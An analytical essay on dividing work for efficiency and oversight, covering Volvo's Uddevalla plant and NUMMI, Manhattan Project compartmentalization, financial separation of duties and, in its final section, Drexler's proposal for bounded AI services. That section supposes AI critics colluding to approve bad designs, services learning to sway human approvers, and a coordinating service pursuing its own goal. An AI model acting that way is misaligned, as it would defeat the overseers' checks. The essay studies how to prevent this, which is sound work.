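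Each team at Uddevalla had seven to ten members and no supervisor. It chose its own leader, picked new members and decided when to work overtime. The car stood still while the team worked on it. According to *Technological Change and Its Institutional Constraints* (Hancké, 1993), a worker spent about two hours on roughly a quarter of the car, such as the whole interior. Some workers learned to build an entire car, and one did it alone in ten hours, not counting a few hours of materials handling.

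Uddevalla tested much larger tasks, but it still divided some of the work. Employees outside the assembly teams packed the parts into kits, which automatic vehicles brought to the teams. Volvo's main plant at Torslanda, in Gothenburg, supplied the painted bodies.

NUMMI took over a former GM plant and hired about 85 percent of its workforce from people GM had laid off there. Teams of four or five worked under a team leader on a conventional assembly line. Workers learned to time their own jobs with a stopwatch, compare different ways of doing them and write down the best one. Once managers and engineers agreed that it was the best, everyone on every shift had to follow it. Adler and Cole called this "democratic Taylorism".

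### Hours, defects and absence

The table gives the main figures in the dispute. The complaint figures come from surveys by the market research firm J.D. Power, which asked customers about problems in the first 90 days.

| Measure | Uddevalla | NUMMI | Torslanda | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per car, 1986 | – | 20.8 | – | Adler and Cole |
| Hours per car, mid-1991 | 50 | – | 40 | Adler and Cole, from the *New York Times* |
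| Hours per car, October 1992 | 38.8 (6 of them office work) | – | 42 | Sandberg |
| Complaints per 100 cars, 1992 | 124 | 83 | 144 | Berggren; Adler and Cole for NUMMI |
| Initial training | 16 months | – | – | Hancké |
| Absence | 22% (1990) | about 3% | – | Adler and Cole |
| Training cost per car at annual model changes, 1990–92 (Torslanda = 100) | 40 | – | 100 | Berggren |

The hours for Uddevalla and NUMMI cover different work, because Uddevalla did only final assembly, while car plants usually weld and paint bodies too. In their postscript, Adler and Cole tried to correct for this. They took 1989 averages from an MIT research program and kept 54 percent of the hours, to exclude welding, painting and office work. For Uddevalla, they started with Berggren's figure of 36 hours in the autumn of 1992, subtracted 3.6 hours for the car's size, its many options and some extra assembly work,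 and then subtracted 20 percent for absence. That left 25.9 hours, compared with adjusted averages of 30.8 for European luxury cars, 19.2 for ordinary European cars and 9.1 for Japanese luxury cars. If the same 54 percent applies to NUMMI, its 20.8 hours become about 11.

Hancké made Uddevalla look better by comparing its 32 hours in November 1992 with a European luxury average of about 40, adjusted for welding and painting. But he assumed that assembly made up 53 percent of the work, which would reduce the original average of 57 hours to about 30. Uddevalla was thus close to the European luxury average or somewhat better, and far behind the Japanese.

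Absence rates are a poor guide to how workers felt about their jobs. Long-term disability accounted for 10 of the 22 percentage points of absence at Uddevalla, Swedish sick leave was generous, and NUMMI was strict about attendance. Still, a 1992 survey found workers at Uddevalla about as satisfied as those at Torslanda, which disappointed the managers. At NUMMI, 90 percent of workers said in 1991 that they were satisfied or very satisfied. Berggren pointed out that car plants in the United States paid far more than most unskilled jobs, which helped Japanese companies hire selectively.

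Long jobs took many months to learn, but they made the yearly model changes easier. According to Berggren, the best teams at Uddevalla were back to 95 percent of normal speed after two or three cars, and the slowest after five or six. Torslanda took twice as long to recover. Berggren wrote in the 1994 article that Uddevalla spent about as much on tools per car as Torslanda, but in the later chapter that it spent 25 percent less. The model changes were minor ones to an old model, so they are weak evidence of how the plant would have coped with a new one.

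### How each plant learned

Adler and Cole's main argument was about improvement over time. If a worker finds a way to save two seconds when fitting a bracket, that is more than 3 percent of a 60-second job, so it shows up on a stopwatch and the next shift can copy it. In a two-hour job, the same saving is less than 0.03 percent and is lost among the ordinary differences between cars. Adler and Cole thought Uddevalla's workers learned a great deal as individuals but had no good way to pass improvements from team to team. When Adler and Cole visited in 1991, they heard that workers had no detailed documents on how to do each task or how long it should take.

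But workers with long jobs can notice problems that are hard to see in short ones. In the summer of 1991, assemblers at Uddevalla found that tightening a coupling bent a fuel pipe until it touched the plastic fuel tank, and it might have worn a hole in the tank. At Torslanda, where nobody had reported the fault, one person put a pipe on the tank, another fitted a second pipe to the body, and a third installed the tank and joined the pipes. At Uddevalla, one person did the last two jobs and saw what happened to the pipe. Henrik Blomgren and Bo Karlson, who describe the case in Sandberg's book, don't claim that workers at Torslanda could never have found the problem.

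Berggren objected first that Adler and Cole were comparing plants that made different cars. Adler and Cole had conceded in a note that Toyota's cars ranked first in the industry for ease of manufacture and Volvo's fifteenth. Berggren added that Toyota's body parts were much more precise. NUMMI also ran much closer to full capacity, while Uddevalla used only half its single-shift capacity in 1991 and 1992, so Uddevalla's fixed staff had fewer cars to work on. Finally, NUMMI had adopted a system that Toyota had refined for decades, while Uddevalla was still working out a new one.

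He therefore looked at the rate of improvement. From the autumn of 1990 until Volvo announced the closure in November 1992, Uddevalla cut its assembly time by about an hour per car every month. In 1992, a new manager removed layers of hierarchy and had engineers spend half their time building cars with the teams. The plant also started a program to collect small improvements and share them between teams.

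In their postscript, Adler and Cole doubted that the improvement would have lasted. They replied that any new plant improves quickly at first, and that people at Uddevalla knew they had little time to prove themselves. The size of the early gains is also uncertain. Hancké put the 1990 figure at about 120 hours, while Berggren reported an average of 70 hours in the first year and 59 by the end of 1990.

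The exchange partly conflates standard methods with short tasks. Berggren accepted that teams needed reliable standards for critical operations, and reported that Uddevalla began introducing written procedures in 1991. A worker can follow a written standard for each step of a two-hour job. Adler and Cole make a good case for writing such standards, but a weaker one for giving each step to a different person.

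Short tasks also leave workers waiting, a problem that long tasks largely avoid. Suppose a line moves every 60 seconds, and three workers have jobs that take 60, 54 and 48 seconds. Together they wait for 18 of every 180 seconds, or 10 percent of the time. Cars with different options make it harder to even out the jobs. Adler and Cole thought NUMMI dealt with this well enough by using flexible workers and changing equipment quickly.

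Teams at Uddevalla could spend longer on one car without holding up another team, so the plant could easily build cars to order. In November 1992, customers had individually ordered 70 percent of its cars, twice the share at Torslanda. Berggren estimated that a car built to order spent ten weeks less in storage than one built to a forecast. At 100 kronor a day, the saving, which isn't counted in hours per car, was 7,000 kronor, or about the cost of 35 hours of assembly work.

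### Better comparisons for the strong thesis

Comparing NUMMI with GM's old Fremont plant keeps more things the same, because NUMMI used the same site and many of the same workers. The old plant needed 43.1 hours per car in 1978, and NUMMI needed 20.8 in 1986. The old plant was already an assembly line, so finer division of labor is unlikely to explain why the hours fell by about half. Toyota also brought a different car, different management and a much stricter way of supplying parts.

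Uddevalla and Torslanda make an even better comparison because they assembled the same Volvo models in the same years. By late 1992, Uddevalla took about as many hours to assemble a car as Torslanda, and its cars had slightly fewer defects. Within Uddevalla, teams with cycles of an hour and a half were not significantly faster than those with cycles of three and a half hours. Both results favor the strong thesis that dividing work into small tasks brings no gain in efficiency.

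However, Torslanda was a weak competitor. Like Uddevalla, it had far too little work, and Berggren admits that it was not very productive by European standards. Volvo's assembly line in Ghent, Belgium, took 25 hours to assemble a car, which Uddevalla hoped to match in 1993. This shows that matching Torslanda was a modest achievement, though it doesn't prove that the assembly line was the better method, because Ghent made a newer model. Nobody tried Uddevalla's method on a car as easy to assemble as Toyota's, or gave it decades to improve.

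The result is also weak evidence about earlier factories. Uddevalla depended on computers and automatic vehicles to get the right parts to dozens of teams. Even if large tasks were as efficient as small ones in 1992, an employer in 1920 may not have been able to organize the large ones.

### Too many factories

Volvo's sales of large cars fell from 280,000 in 1989 to 200,000 in 1992, and its plants in Ghent and Gothenburg (Torslanda) could make 300,000 between them. The company decided to close both Uddevalla and Kalmar, an older plant that had also moved away from the traditional line. Kalmar had the best quality of the three Swedish plants and needed fewer hours per car than Torslanda, so poor performance can't explain the decision, as Adler and Cole agreed. Neither Uddevalla nor Kalmar could weld or paint a body, which made them easier to do without.

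Volvo said that closing the plants would save 350 million kronor a year. In his chapter for Sandberg, Berggren argued that 100 million of this was only an accounting change. Uddevalla's own representatives on the company's study team thought that closing their plant would save 50 million a year. They had a reason to prefer a low figure, and the managers who favored Gothenburg had a reason to prefer a high one.

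Company politics also worked against Uddevalla. The French carmaker Renault, Volvo's partner and a major shareholder, wanted Volvo to cut capacity and publicly criticized its small plants. Torslanda had lost 4,500 jobs since 1988, and its unions supported closing the other two plants to protect the jobs that remained. The employee representatives on Volvo's board also voted for the closures, though the national union had helped design Uddevalla.

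Hancké concluded that politics, not economics, closed the plant. That goes too far, because the company could make 50 percent more cars than it sold, which gave it a strong economic reason to close plants. Politics is more useful for explaining why it chose these plants, but their small size and lack of body shops may have been reason enough.

Sandberg suggests another possible motive, that managers found it hard to control a plant whose productivity depended so much on its teams. This would support the weak thesis, but he offers no direct evidence that it influenced the decision. Labor market conditions are better documented. Volvo had built Uddevalla to attract workers when they were scarce. By 1992 unemployment had risen sharply, and a Volvo executive told Adler and Cole that the company would no longer build such a plant.

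In January 1995 Volvo announced that it would reopen Uddevalla to make convertibles and coupes in the same way as before, while using assembly lines for models it made in larger numbers. By 2007 the plant was making a convertible on a flow system, according to Sandberg's preface to the digital edition.

### Small tasks without a planning room

Taylor's planning room divided the work and took the choice of method away from the workers. NUMMI kept the small tasks but gave workers some say in the method. In 1991, workers made more than 10,000 suggestions, and managers implemented over 80 percent of them. The union helped select team leaders, and managers had promised to consult it before layoffs, schedule changes and major investments.

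Workers still had limited control. They helped decide how to do a job, but the line set the pace, and managers had to approve a new method before workers could use it. The number of suggestions may also exaggerate the workers' influence. Berggren reported that at a Mitsubishi plant in Japan, managers credited half of the productivity gains of the 1980s to designs that were easier to manufacture and 30 percent to automation. They credited the other 20 percent to improvements in the workplace, where specialized teams played the main role. He had no such breakdown for NUMMI.

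Workers' influence differed widely between plants that divided their work in similar ways. At Torslanda, which also had an assembly line, workers had no part in writing the procedures. Adler and Cole thought workers had less say in Toyota's Japanese plants than at NUMMI, because the Japanese unions were less independent. Mazda's unionized plant in Michigan designed jobs the same way as NUMMI, but a personnel manager there told Berggren in 1993 that the workforce was very unhappy.

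An employer can therefore divide work into one-minute tasks and still leave workers some say in how they do them. But managers can withdraw that say more easily than they can take away the knowledge of how to build a car. At NUMMI, they could have put engineers back in charge of timing the work without changing any job on the line.

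## Work divided openly for oversight: the Manhattan Project and financial controls

Employers in the industrial cases usually justified the division of labor by its output, so historians have had to infer a wish for control from letters, interviews and choices that cost money. In two other settings, people said openly that they divided work to limit what any one person could know or do. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project to build an atomic bomb, divided secret information among its workers. Accountants divide the handling of a single payment among several clerks.

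### Groves's rule

Groves took over the Manhattan Project in September 1942. In his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part* (2025), he wrote that people learned their own part of the effort "and nothing more". This practice of giving people only the information their jobs require is called compartmentalization. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

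According to the National Counterintelligence Center's official history, *Security and the Manhattan Project*, project leaders wanted to keep Germany and Japan from learning about the bomb, since Germany might then speed up its own work or send spies and saboteurs. They also wanted to use the weapon by surprise. The policy predated Groves, since the government committee in charge of uranium research had been under a rule of "strict compartmentalization" since June 1940.

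Groves claimed that the rule made the project more efficient, as well as more secure, because it made people "stick to their knitting". He was probably right about much of the workforce. Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but as only one of many parts of the project. A pipefitter could install pipes well without knowing what the factory made, much as Prony's calculators could add without knowing any other mathematics.

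When security and speed clearly conflicted, Groves chose speed. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists were designing the bomb. In June 1943, a counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. The next month, Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared and called him "absolutely essential to the project".

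### Szilard's two halves

The physicist Leo Szilard, who had worked on uranium with Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the work by about 18 months.

Szilard's main example came from before Groves's time. Whether a bomb could be small enough to use depended on how the rare, light form of uranium behaved and whether enough of it could be separated from ordinary uranium. Szilard's group had made the relevant nuclear measurements, while Harold Urey, a chemist at the same university, was working on separation. Szilard wrote that contact with Urey became inadequate, and that his group therefore failed to realize that the separated uranium would make a small bomb. A handful of physicists in Britain, who were free to discuss both subjects, did realize it, and the British government told the Americans in mid-1941.

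Good documentation shows that the British worked this out first, but the figure of 18 months is Szilard's estimate and looks high. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, had worked out the main point by March 1940, about 15 months before the Americans heard of it. The American rule dated only from June 1940, so it can account for at most about a year of the delay.

It also may not have been the only cause. When the physicist Mark Oliphant came over from Britain in 1941, he found that Fermi wanted to know whether a reactor would work and had no interest in bombs. Even if the country had learned a year earlier that a bomb was possible, it might not have produced one a year earlier, because it still had to build the factories.

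Szilard supported some secrecy. He had pressed other physicists to stop publishing their results on uranium so that Germany could not use them. But he objected to restrictions on communication between people working on the same problem.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, described how young soldiers there ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, and they began to improve the procedure and to work at night without supervision. Feynman said the group had needed nine months for three problems before this and then did nine in three months, which is nine times as fast. Part of the gain came from running several problems through the machines at once, and practice must have helped too, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of secrecy alone.

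The other example concerned safety at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where factories separated the uranium. In Feynman's account, the army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were harmless. It did not know that a far smaller amount can start a chain reaction in water, and the plant handled uranium in solution. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, noticed the danger. Oppenheimer then insisted that the plant's staff learn enough about the physics to work safely.

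Feynman told these stories some 30 years after the events and may have embellished them, but they still make it hard to believe Groves's claim that the rule always improved efficiency. Nobody has a reliable total for the time lost to the rule, because there was no similar project without compartments.

### Talking inside the fence

Groves allowed one large exception at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer insisted that the scientists needed weekly colloquia and other exchanges to solve difficult problems. According to the Nuclear Museum, this openness was limited to the top scientists and stayed "inside the fence". Because the laboratory was isolated and censors read the mail, Groves could relax the barriers between the scientists and still tightly restrict what information left the site.

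The exception also shows that compartmentalization hinders work most when the problem is still unsolved. A supervisor can decide what a pipefitter needs to know because the drawings already exist, but nobody could decide this for the scientists because nobody knew yet which facts would matter.

To limit the harm from dividing the work, Groves also had a rule that anyone who thought something would delay the project by even a day was supposed to telephone him directly. This would work for a late delivery or a broken pump, but it would have done little for Szilard's group, who could not report that they lacked a fact they didn't know existed.

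### The spies at Los Alamos

Compartmentalization did not keep the bomb secret from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, both passed the Soviets information about the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos. Neither knew that the other was spying. Having two sources helped the Soviets check whether the information was genuine.

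Both men worked in the one place where Groves had relaxed his rule. The open discussions may have given them more to pass on, but Fuchs worked on the theory of the bomb, so he would have known a great deal under any rule that let him do his job. David Greenglass, a machinist in the same laboratory, also spied for the Soviets but could offer only rough sketches and descriptions. This suggests that knowing less limited the damage a spy could do, though Greenglass also lacked the training to understand much of what he saw.

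In 1945 the army told the public how well it had kept the Manhattan Project secret. Security officers had investigated suspected Soviet espionage at a laboratory in Berkeley, California, in 1943, but the historian Alex Wellerstein points out on his blog, Nuclear Secrecy, that in 1945 the army did not know about the spying that later became famous. He thinks the army's claim was partly false even without the spies, because newspapers had printed leaks and many politicians and journalists in Washington knew that a new weapon involving atomic energy was coming.

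Groves worried about leaks of this kind because outsiders could put the separated parts back together. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy*, he feared what stray phrases and the names of people or places might lead to. In a passage of his memoir quoted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information* (2025), he wrote that he wanted to keep news of the project out of any publication that a scientifically informed enemy might read. But silence could also reveal secret work, as in 1940, when Soviet physicists guessed that the Americans were working on fission because the names of prominent scientists had disappeared from the journals.

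### One payment and four clerks

Finance offices usually divide permission instead of knowledge. All the clerks may know how the office pays a bill, but under separation of duties, no clerk is allowed to carry out every step alone.

*Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) requires managers to separate the authorizing, recording and reviewing of transactions from the handling of the assets, "so that no one individual controls all key aspects of a transaction or event". The standards are issued by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. According to GAO, this edition took effect with fiscal year 2026, and federal executive agencies must follow it.

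Suppose a company receives a bill for $5,000. One employee authorizes the payment. Another has custody of the money, so he can send it. A bookkeeper records the payment in the ledger, and at the end of the month a fourth person reconciles the accounts by comparing the ledger with the bank statement. The table shows what could happen if one person held two of these jobs.

| Jobs held by one person | Fraud this would allow | How separating the jobs blocks it |
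|---|---|---|
| Authorization and custody | She approves a bill from an invented supplier and sends the $5,000 to herself. | A separate payer sends money only to accounts on a supplier list that she cannot change. |
| Custody and recording | He sends himself $5,000 and records it as a payment for supplies. | A separate bookkeeper finds no approved bill to match the payment. |
| Custody and reconciliation | He sends himself $5,000, leaves it out of the ledger and reports that the accounts agree. | A separate reviewer finds a withdrawal on the bank statement that is missing from the ledger. |
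| Authorization and recording | She approves $5,000 for work a friend never did and charges it to a budget that nobody watches. | A separate bookkeeper charges it to the correct budget, and the manager there asks what it was for. |

Separating the bookkeeper from the person who reconciles the accounts mostly catches mistakes, because neither can move money. If the bookkeeper enters $5,000 as $500, someone else is more likely to notice.

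Even this arrangement can fail if the employee who authorizes payments secretly owns a real company on the supplier list. She can approve its bill for goods that never arrived, and the payer, the bookkeeper and the reviewer will all see a properly approved payment. To prevent this, the company has to divide authorization again, for example by having a warehouse worker confirm that the goods arrived.

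A small office may not have four people, so GAO tells managers to design other controls when separation isn't practical. The Washington State Auditor's Office, in *How to segregate duties to help comply with federal grant rules*, likewise advises that governments too small to divide the work have someone monitor it.

### Frauds by one person and by several

Separating duties makes it hard for one person to steal, but two people can get around the control by combining their duties. In *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, counted the people involved in each case of fraud against the organization they worked for.

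| People involved | Share of cases | Lower quartile of losses | Median loss | Upper quartile of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $12,000 | $55,000 | $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $35,000 | $125,000 | $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $65,000 | $324,000 | $1,600,000 |

The median loss from fraud by three or more people was almost six times the median for one person. Even the lower quartile for these larger groups was above the median for people who acted alone. ACFE thinks this is partly because people who work together can get around controls more easily.

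That is plausible, but the figures don't prove it. Larger frauds may need more people, and senior people may both steal more and find helpers more easily. Some frauds, such as bribery, require a second person. The comparison also doesn't show whether the victim organizations had separated duties. When ACFE asked about the main weakness behind each fraud, a third of the answers were a lack of controls, and 19 percent were someone overriding existing controls.

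The sample has limits too. ACFE surveyed certified fraud examiners online about the largest case each had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402. The investigation had to be finished, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. The sample therefore leaves out each examiner's smaller cases and frauds that nobody discovered. If groups hide their frauds better than individuals do, the true share of collusion could be higher than 49 percent. It could also be lower, because choosing the largest case probably favors groups.

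The figures still allow a rough estimate of whether separation is worth its cost. Suppose a company makes 400 payments a month, and dividing each one among four people takes four minutes longer in total than having one person do everything. That adds about 27 hours a month, or $9,600 a year at $30 an hour. If a typical fraud by one person costs $55,000, the company breaks even by preventing one every five or six years. The ACFE median comes from each examiner's largest case, so an ordinary theft is probably smaller, and the company would have to prevent thefts more often to break even.

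### Conditions for separation to work

Having four clerks does little good if they all answer to the same dishonest manager. Suppose one clerk in 20 would agree to take part in a theft. If two clerks decide independently, both would agree in only one pair out of 400. But their decisions may be related, because they are friends, fear the same boss or have the same grievance. The chance that both agree is then

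p² + rp(1 − p)

where p is the chance that one clerk agrees and r is the correlation between their decisions, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. With p at 5 percent and r at 0.3, both would agree in about one pair out of 60. With r at 1, the company is no safer with two clerks than with one. The same problem arises for AI systems, among which Drexler discusses collusion.

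Independence inside the company isn't enough either. When ACFE asked who else had taken part in a fraud, 48 percent of the answers were other employees, but 29 percent were suppliers and 11 percent were customers. A company can move a clerk to another office, but it has much less control over his friendships with suppliers.

Involving more people also creates more witnesses. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the frauds in ACFE's sample, and more than half of the tips came from employees. A second clerk who refuses to take part can therefore report the fraud as well as block the payment, if he has someone safe to tell.

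Separating duties also depends on complete records. GAO asks that records include every transaction, and only transactions that really happened. If a cashier pockets $50 from a sale before entering it in the register, the register total and the bank deposit will still match. The person who reconciles them can't find the theft without other evidence, such as a count of the stock.

Secrets are even harder to check in this way, because passing them on doesn't leave a shortfall as stealing money does. Los Alamos still had all its information after Fuchs passed it on. The project could record who had seen a document, but not what a scientist remembered and told someone else. Groves therefore had to rely on prevention much more than an accountant does.

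Finally, someone has to see enough of the whole to notice when the parts don't fit. In a company, the person who reconciles the accounts does this. At Columbia, nobody put the nuclear measurements together with the work on separation. Groves tried to fill this role for the whole Manhattan Project. He read the security files himself because he thought security officers would not understand why much of the material mattered.

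But someone also has to check the person who sees everything. In a finance office, the reviewer can look at every payment but cannot make one. Groves had both broad knowledge and broad power, and few people were in a position to question him. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, he said he did not know whether President Roosevelt ever asked about the project. As far as he knew, word reached the president only through the science administrator Vannevar Bush, who sometimes also spoke to Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins.

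GAO warns that separating duties reduces the risk of managers overriding controls but cannot eliminate it, because employees may collude. The risk is greatest at the top of an organization, where people can tell others to ignore the rules. Owners and executives committed only 16 percent of the frauds in ACFE's sample, but the median loss in their cases was $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees.

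## Drexler's proposal for many AI services in place of one agent

A finance office separates duties because its managers can't be sure that every clerk is honest. AI researchers have discussed a similar problem with future systems more capable than the people in charge of them. In the version that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in 2014, developers build a single agent that can do almost any task (an artificial general intelligence, or AGI), improves its own abilities and pursues broad goals in the world. If the agent's goals turned out to be wrong, people might not be able to stop it.

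Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked. He argued that people could have all the useful abilities of such an agent without building one. He proposed instead a large collection of AI services, each performing a bounded task with bounded time and resources.

Drexler's standard example was translation. A translation system takes in one text, produces another, and then stops. A very good one might contain a lot of knowledge about chemistry, history and psychology, because translating a text requires understanding it, but it would use this knowledge only to translate. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2019), compared the idea to machinery. A human body can run, lift and fight, but people built the car, the crane and the gun as three separate machines.

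A fixed list of services would not be general, so Drexler included services that develop other services. If someone needed a task done that no existing system could do, the development services would build and test one that could. He called this arrangement comprehensive AI services. AI would improve through many separate projects, as a research field does. He expected people to do less and less of the technical work but to keep describing the tasks and judging the results. This resembles Braverman's separation of conception from execution, with people on the conception side, although AI systems would also do much of the planning.

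### One design from request to approval

Drexler worked out the division of labor in most detail for engineering design. He chose this example because a good design system would have to model the world, make plans and talk to people, the same abilities that make a single agent seem dangerous.

Suppose a town wants a footbridge. One service talks to the town's engineers, looks at their sketches and writes an informal description of what they want. A second turns the description into a technical specification, with a span, a load and a budget, and asks the engineers about any conflicts. Other services propose designs, simulate them and score them against the specification, repeating these steps until some designs score well. A shared library stores useful designs for later projects.

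The designs that pass then face critics and rival proposals. One critic might look for dangerous vibrations, and another for costs missing from the proposal. Another service, having learned from news, fiction, law and other records of people's opinions, predicts what people would object to. It can drop a design that would obviously upset the residents, or ask the engineers about a feature they forgot to mention. The town council receives several designs, with the costs and risks of each, and chooses one. After the bridge opens, the services monitor it for problems nobody foresaw.

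The council's approval is a weak check if the proposing service has learned to be persuasive. Suppose design A would be worth 80 to the town and has a 50 percent chance of being accepted, while design B would be worth 60 and has a 90 percent chance. If training rewards the service for the expected results of its proposals, A scores 40 and B scores 54, so the service learns to favor designs the council is likely to accept. Drexler proposed scoring each design by how well it would work if the council accepted it. A then scores 80 and B scores 60, and the service gains nothing by influencing the council. He warned that competition could still favor persuasive systems, because developers sell more of a product whose advice people like.

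Drexler thought such oversight was part of good design work, since an engineer who ignores the client will design a bridge the client doesn't want. A single agent would have to carry out the same steps internally, but with separate services the specification passes from one system to another, and a person can read it on the way. Taylor's planning room gave managers a similar advantage by putting plans for the work on paper.

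Drexler thought people needed to intervene much less in basic AI research, because a new algorithm has no direct effect on the world until somebody applies it. The same is true of the system doing the research only if that system can't act outside its task.

### Limits on what each service knows

Drexler accepted that people might never understand the inside of a neural network, so he looked for ways to control it from outside. The simplest was to limit the information it receives. A component "cannot transfer information that it does not have", he wrote, however it encodes its messages. The town's bridge-scoring service, for example, needs data on loads and materials but not the names of the council members who will vote on the result.

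Developers can also control what a system remembers by running a fixed copy that starts each task afresh, while a separate process collects experience and trains the next version. They can limit the system's computing power too. Drexler argued that a system under strong pressure to do one job efficiently will lose abilities that don't help with that job, just as a racing car has no room for a busload of passengers. Finally, people can monitor which other services a system calls on. A system that organizes food production would normally use a delivery service, but a request for help making nerve poisons should set off an alarm.

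These limits are close to Groves's rule that workers should learn only what their jobs required, and they share its main weakness, which is that somebody has to know in advance which facts will matter. If nobody gives the scoring service the fact that the river floods every spring, it may approve a bridge that is too low, without enough information to detect the omission.

### Competing services and the risk of collusion

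Drexler also relied on services that check one another. Developers can ask several systems for proposals, have others review them, and have one team of systems attack what another has built. These are ordinary engineering practices, but they require reviewers who are independent of the designers and of each other.

Adding critics helps much more when their mistakes are independent. Suppose each critic misses a dangerous design one time in five. Five independent critics would all miss it about once in 3,000 times, but if they all miss the same designs, five catch no more than one would. Extra critics also raise more false objections. If each wrongly objects to 5 percent of sound designs, five independent critics will object to about 23 percent of them, and someone has to look into each case.

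Critics that collude would be worse than critics that make the same mistakes, because they would approve a bad design on purpose. Drexler listed conditions that make collusion easier or harder, along with ways to build a system in which it is harder.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | How to build it in |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Ask several different systems for answers |
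| The plan works even if some refuse to join | One refusal ruins the plan | Let any one critic expose a bad answer |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives | Have some systems propose and others look for faults |
| Repeated dealings that everyone can observe | Single decisions that others mostly can't observe | Use fixed copies with no memory of earlier problems |
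| All of them know these circumstances | Each knows little about the circumstances | Give each system only the information its task requires |

The row on repeated dealings has a close parallel among people. Two clerks who work together every month can return favors and punish betrayals, but a system that starts each problem with no memory of earlier ones can do neither.

Drexler also considered an extreme case in which very intelligent systems work out that others like them must exist and arrive at the same plan without communicating. He replied that systems this intelligent would also realize that some of the others were critics with opposing roles and that deception was risky. His reply is reasonable if the critics really differ, but much less reassuring if they are copies of one system with different instructions, because whatever reasoning leads one copy to deceive could lead the others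 to go along.

### Division for the sake of efficiency

Drexler's proposal looks like a division of labor for control, but he didn't ask developers to give up much for it. He wrote that the model solves a range of problems "without sacrificing efficiency or generality". Specialists can learn in parallel, and he saw little benefit in merging the daily work of organic chemistry with that of financial management. He cited Smith's pin-makers as an early example of these advantages.

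That puts Drexler closer to Smith and Landes than to Marglin. Applying Marglin's and Braverman's arguments to his services is an imperfect analogy, because they wrote about employers who took power from workers and kept much of the benefit. Better oversight of AI would also protect people who neither build nor buy the systems.

Drexler also denied that developers would have to cut a general system into pieces. In 2019, engineers were already building AI systems by joining separate components, such as those a self-driving car needed for vision and planning. This resembles Landes's account of the watch trade, in which merchants combined the work of existing specialists, more than Braverman's account of an employer breaking up a craft.

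Drexler also differed over knowledge from Braverman's managers, who wanted workers to know less about the whole job. He conceded that dividing a broad task among components with restricted abilities could make AI safer, but he thought that some tasks, such as translation, needed wide knowledge. He therefore proposed limiting what the system does, through its training and the form of its output, without limiting what it knows about the world.

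One of Drexler's examples raises a difficulty that he did not pursue. In a translation system that Google researchers described in 2017, a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks, chosen from thousands. The researchers had not given these networks different jobs, but the networks specialized during training. This division of labor raised performance, and the design allowed the system to be made far larger. But the networks specialized in peculiar mixtures of grammar and meaning, so people had nothing like the bridge's specification to read.

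Drexler expected that the best way to divide knowledge among such components would have soft boundaries, chosen to improve performance and not to restrict any part. The division that makes a system efficient may therefore differ from the one that lets people oversee it. If so, dividing a system for oversight may reduce its performance even if dividing it for efficiency does not.

### Tasks that are hard to divide

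The AI researcher Richard Ngo talked with Drexler over several months before writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do them all. He also thought a system of services was much less likely to cause a catastrophe than an agent with unlimited goals. But he argued that powerful services would be hard to make safe one by one, while weak services would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a single agent.

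Ngo used his own essay as an example of a task that doesn't divide well. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. The impression came from conversations and reading, drew on much else he knew, and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Nuclear measurements and uranium separation had been just as hard to keep apart at Columbia.

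He thought that a system whose parts had roles people could specify and understand would lose to one that learned its own internal organization, though he did not object to modules as such. Systems that learned a whole task at once were already beating systems that people had designed in stages. He also pointed out that if any useful piece of computation counts as a service, then so does each lobe of a human brain.

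Drexler's report contains a reply. He allowed that a single service could learn a complicated task as a whole, so one service could both understand the ideas and write the essay. But that service would be larger and more capable, which is the other half of Ngo's dilemma, and dividing the work less leaves fewer places where a person can inspect it.

Ngo's other main worry was the service that coordinates the rest. To run a long project, it would need to understand the world broadly, plan far ahead and decide what the other services do. If it had a goal of its own, it could use the other services to pursue that goal. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services as well, and thought their real disagreement was whether a coordinator divided this way could compete. As with the reviewer in a finance office, the coordinator would be safer if it could see everything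 but only recommend assignments. Someone would then have to approve the assignments, which would slow the project.

Alexander wrote that Drexler's ideas had come to seem like common sense to him, but he reached no conclusion and had questions about how AI systems would learn. A system planning a defense against nuclear attack, for instance, would have few past examples to learn from and would need something like common sense. According to Alexander, Drexler answered that this might take a new kind of system, with a broad model of the world and the ability to learn as it goes, but that the system could still be a service. Alexander also wondered whether developers would find it easier to train such a system by letting it practice in simulated worlds, and whether this might produce an agent with its own drives. He noted that thinking involves choices, such as which book to read or whose advice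 to ask for, so it may be hard to separate intelligence from agency.

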